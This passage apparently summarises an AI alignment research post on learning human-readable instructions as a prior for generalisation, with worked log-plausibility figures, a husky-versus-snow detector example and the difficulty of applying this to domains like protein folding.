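This is Bayes' rule with a human prior. Suppose the instructions about a fluffy, wolf-like dog have a log plausibility of −10, and the instructions about white pixels have −40. If both explain the training labels equally well, the dog instructions score 30 nats higher. But the prior determines the result only when the fit is nearly equal. If the white-pixel instructions predicted each label just 0.01 nats better, they would gain 100 nats over 10,000 photographs, which outweighs the 30-nat difference in the prior.

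This provides evidence about the function on new kinds of queries. The final model imitates people on the same distribution of photographs it will be used on, so its held-out loss covers the queries that matter, except rare ones. But the model still imitates what people would say after learning from the data, and its loss is no better evidence of the model's own computation or motivations than before.

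The main difficulty is writing instructions that capture everything a network could learn from the data and that people can still understand. Written as text, they may be far too long, and searching over long texts is hard because there is no gradient to follow. Some knowledge may not fit into words at all. A blind person who had to label photographs from text alone would need instructions for detecting edges pixel by pixel.

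The post's alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The blind person could then run the network and reason from its detectors for ears, tails and coats. But a network whose snow detector was labeled "husky" would explain the training photographs just as well. To catch the error, people would have to notice from the network's structure that nothing about ears or fur feeds into the supposed husky detector. They know dogs well enough to do this, but it is much less clear that they could do it for protein folding, where they have no good intuitions about which explanations are plausible.
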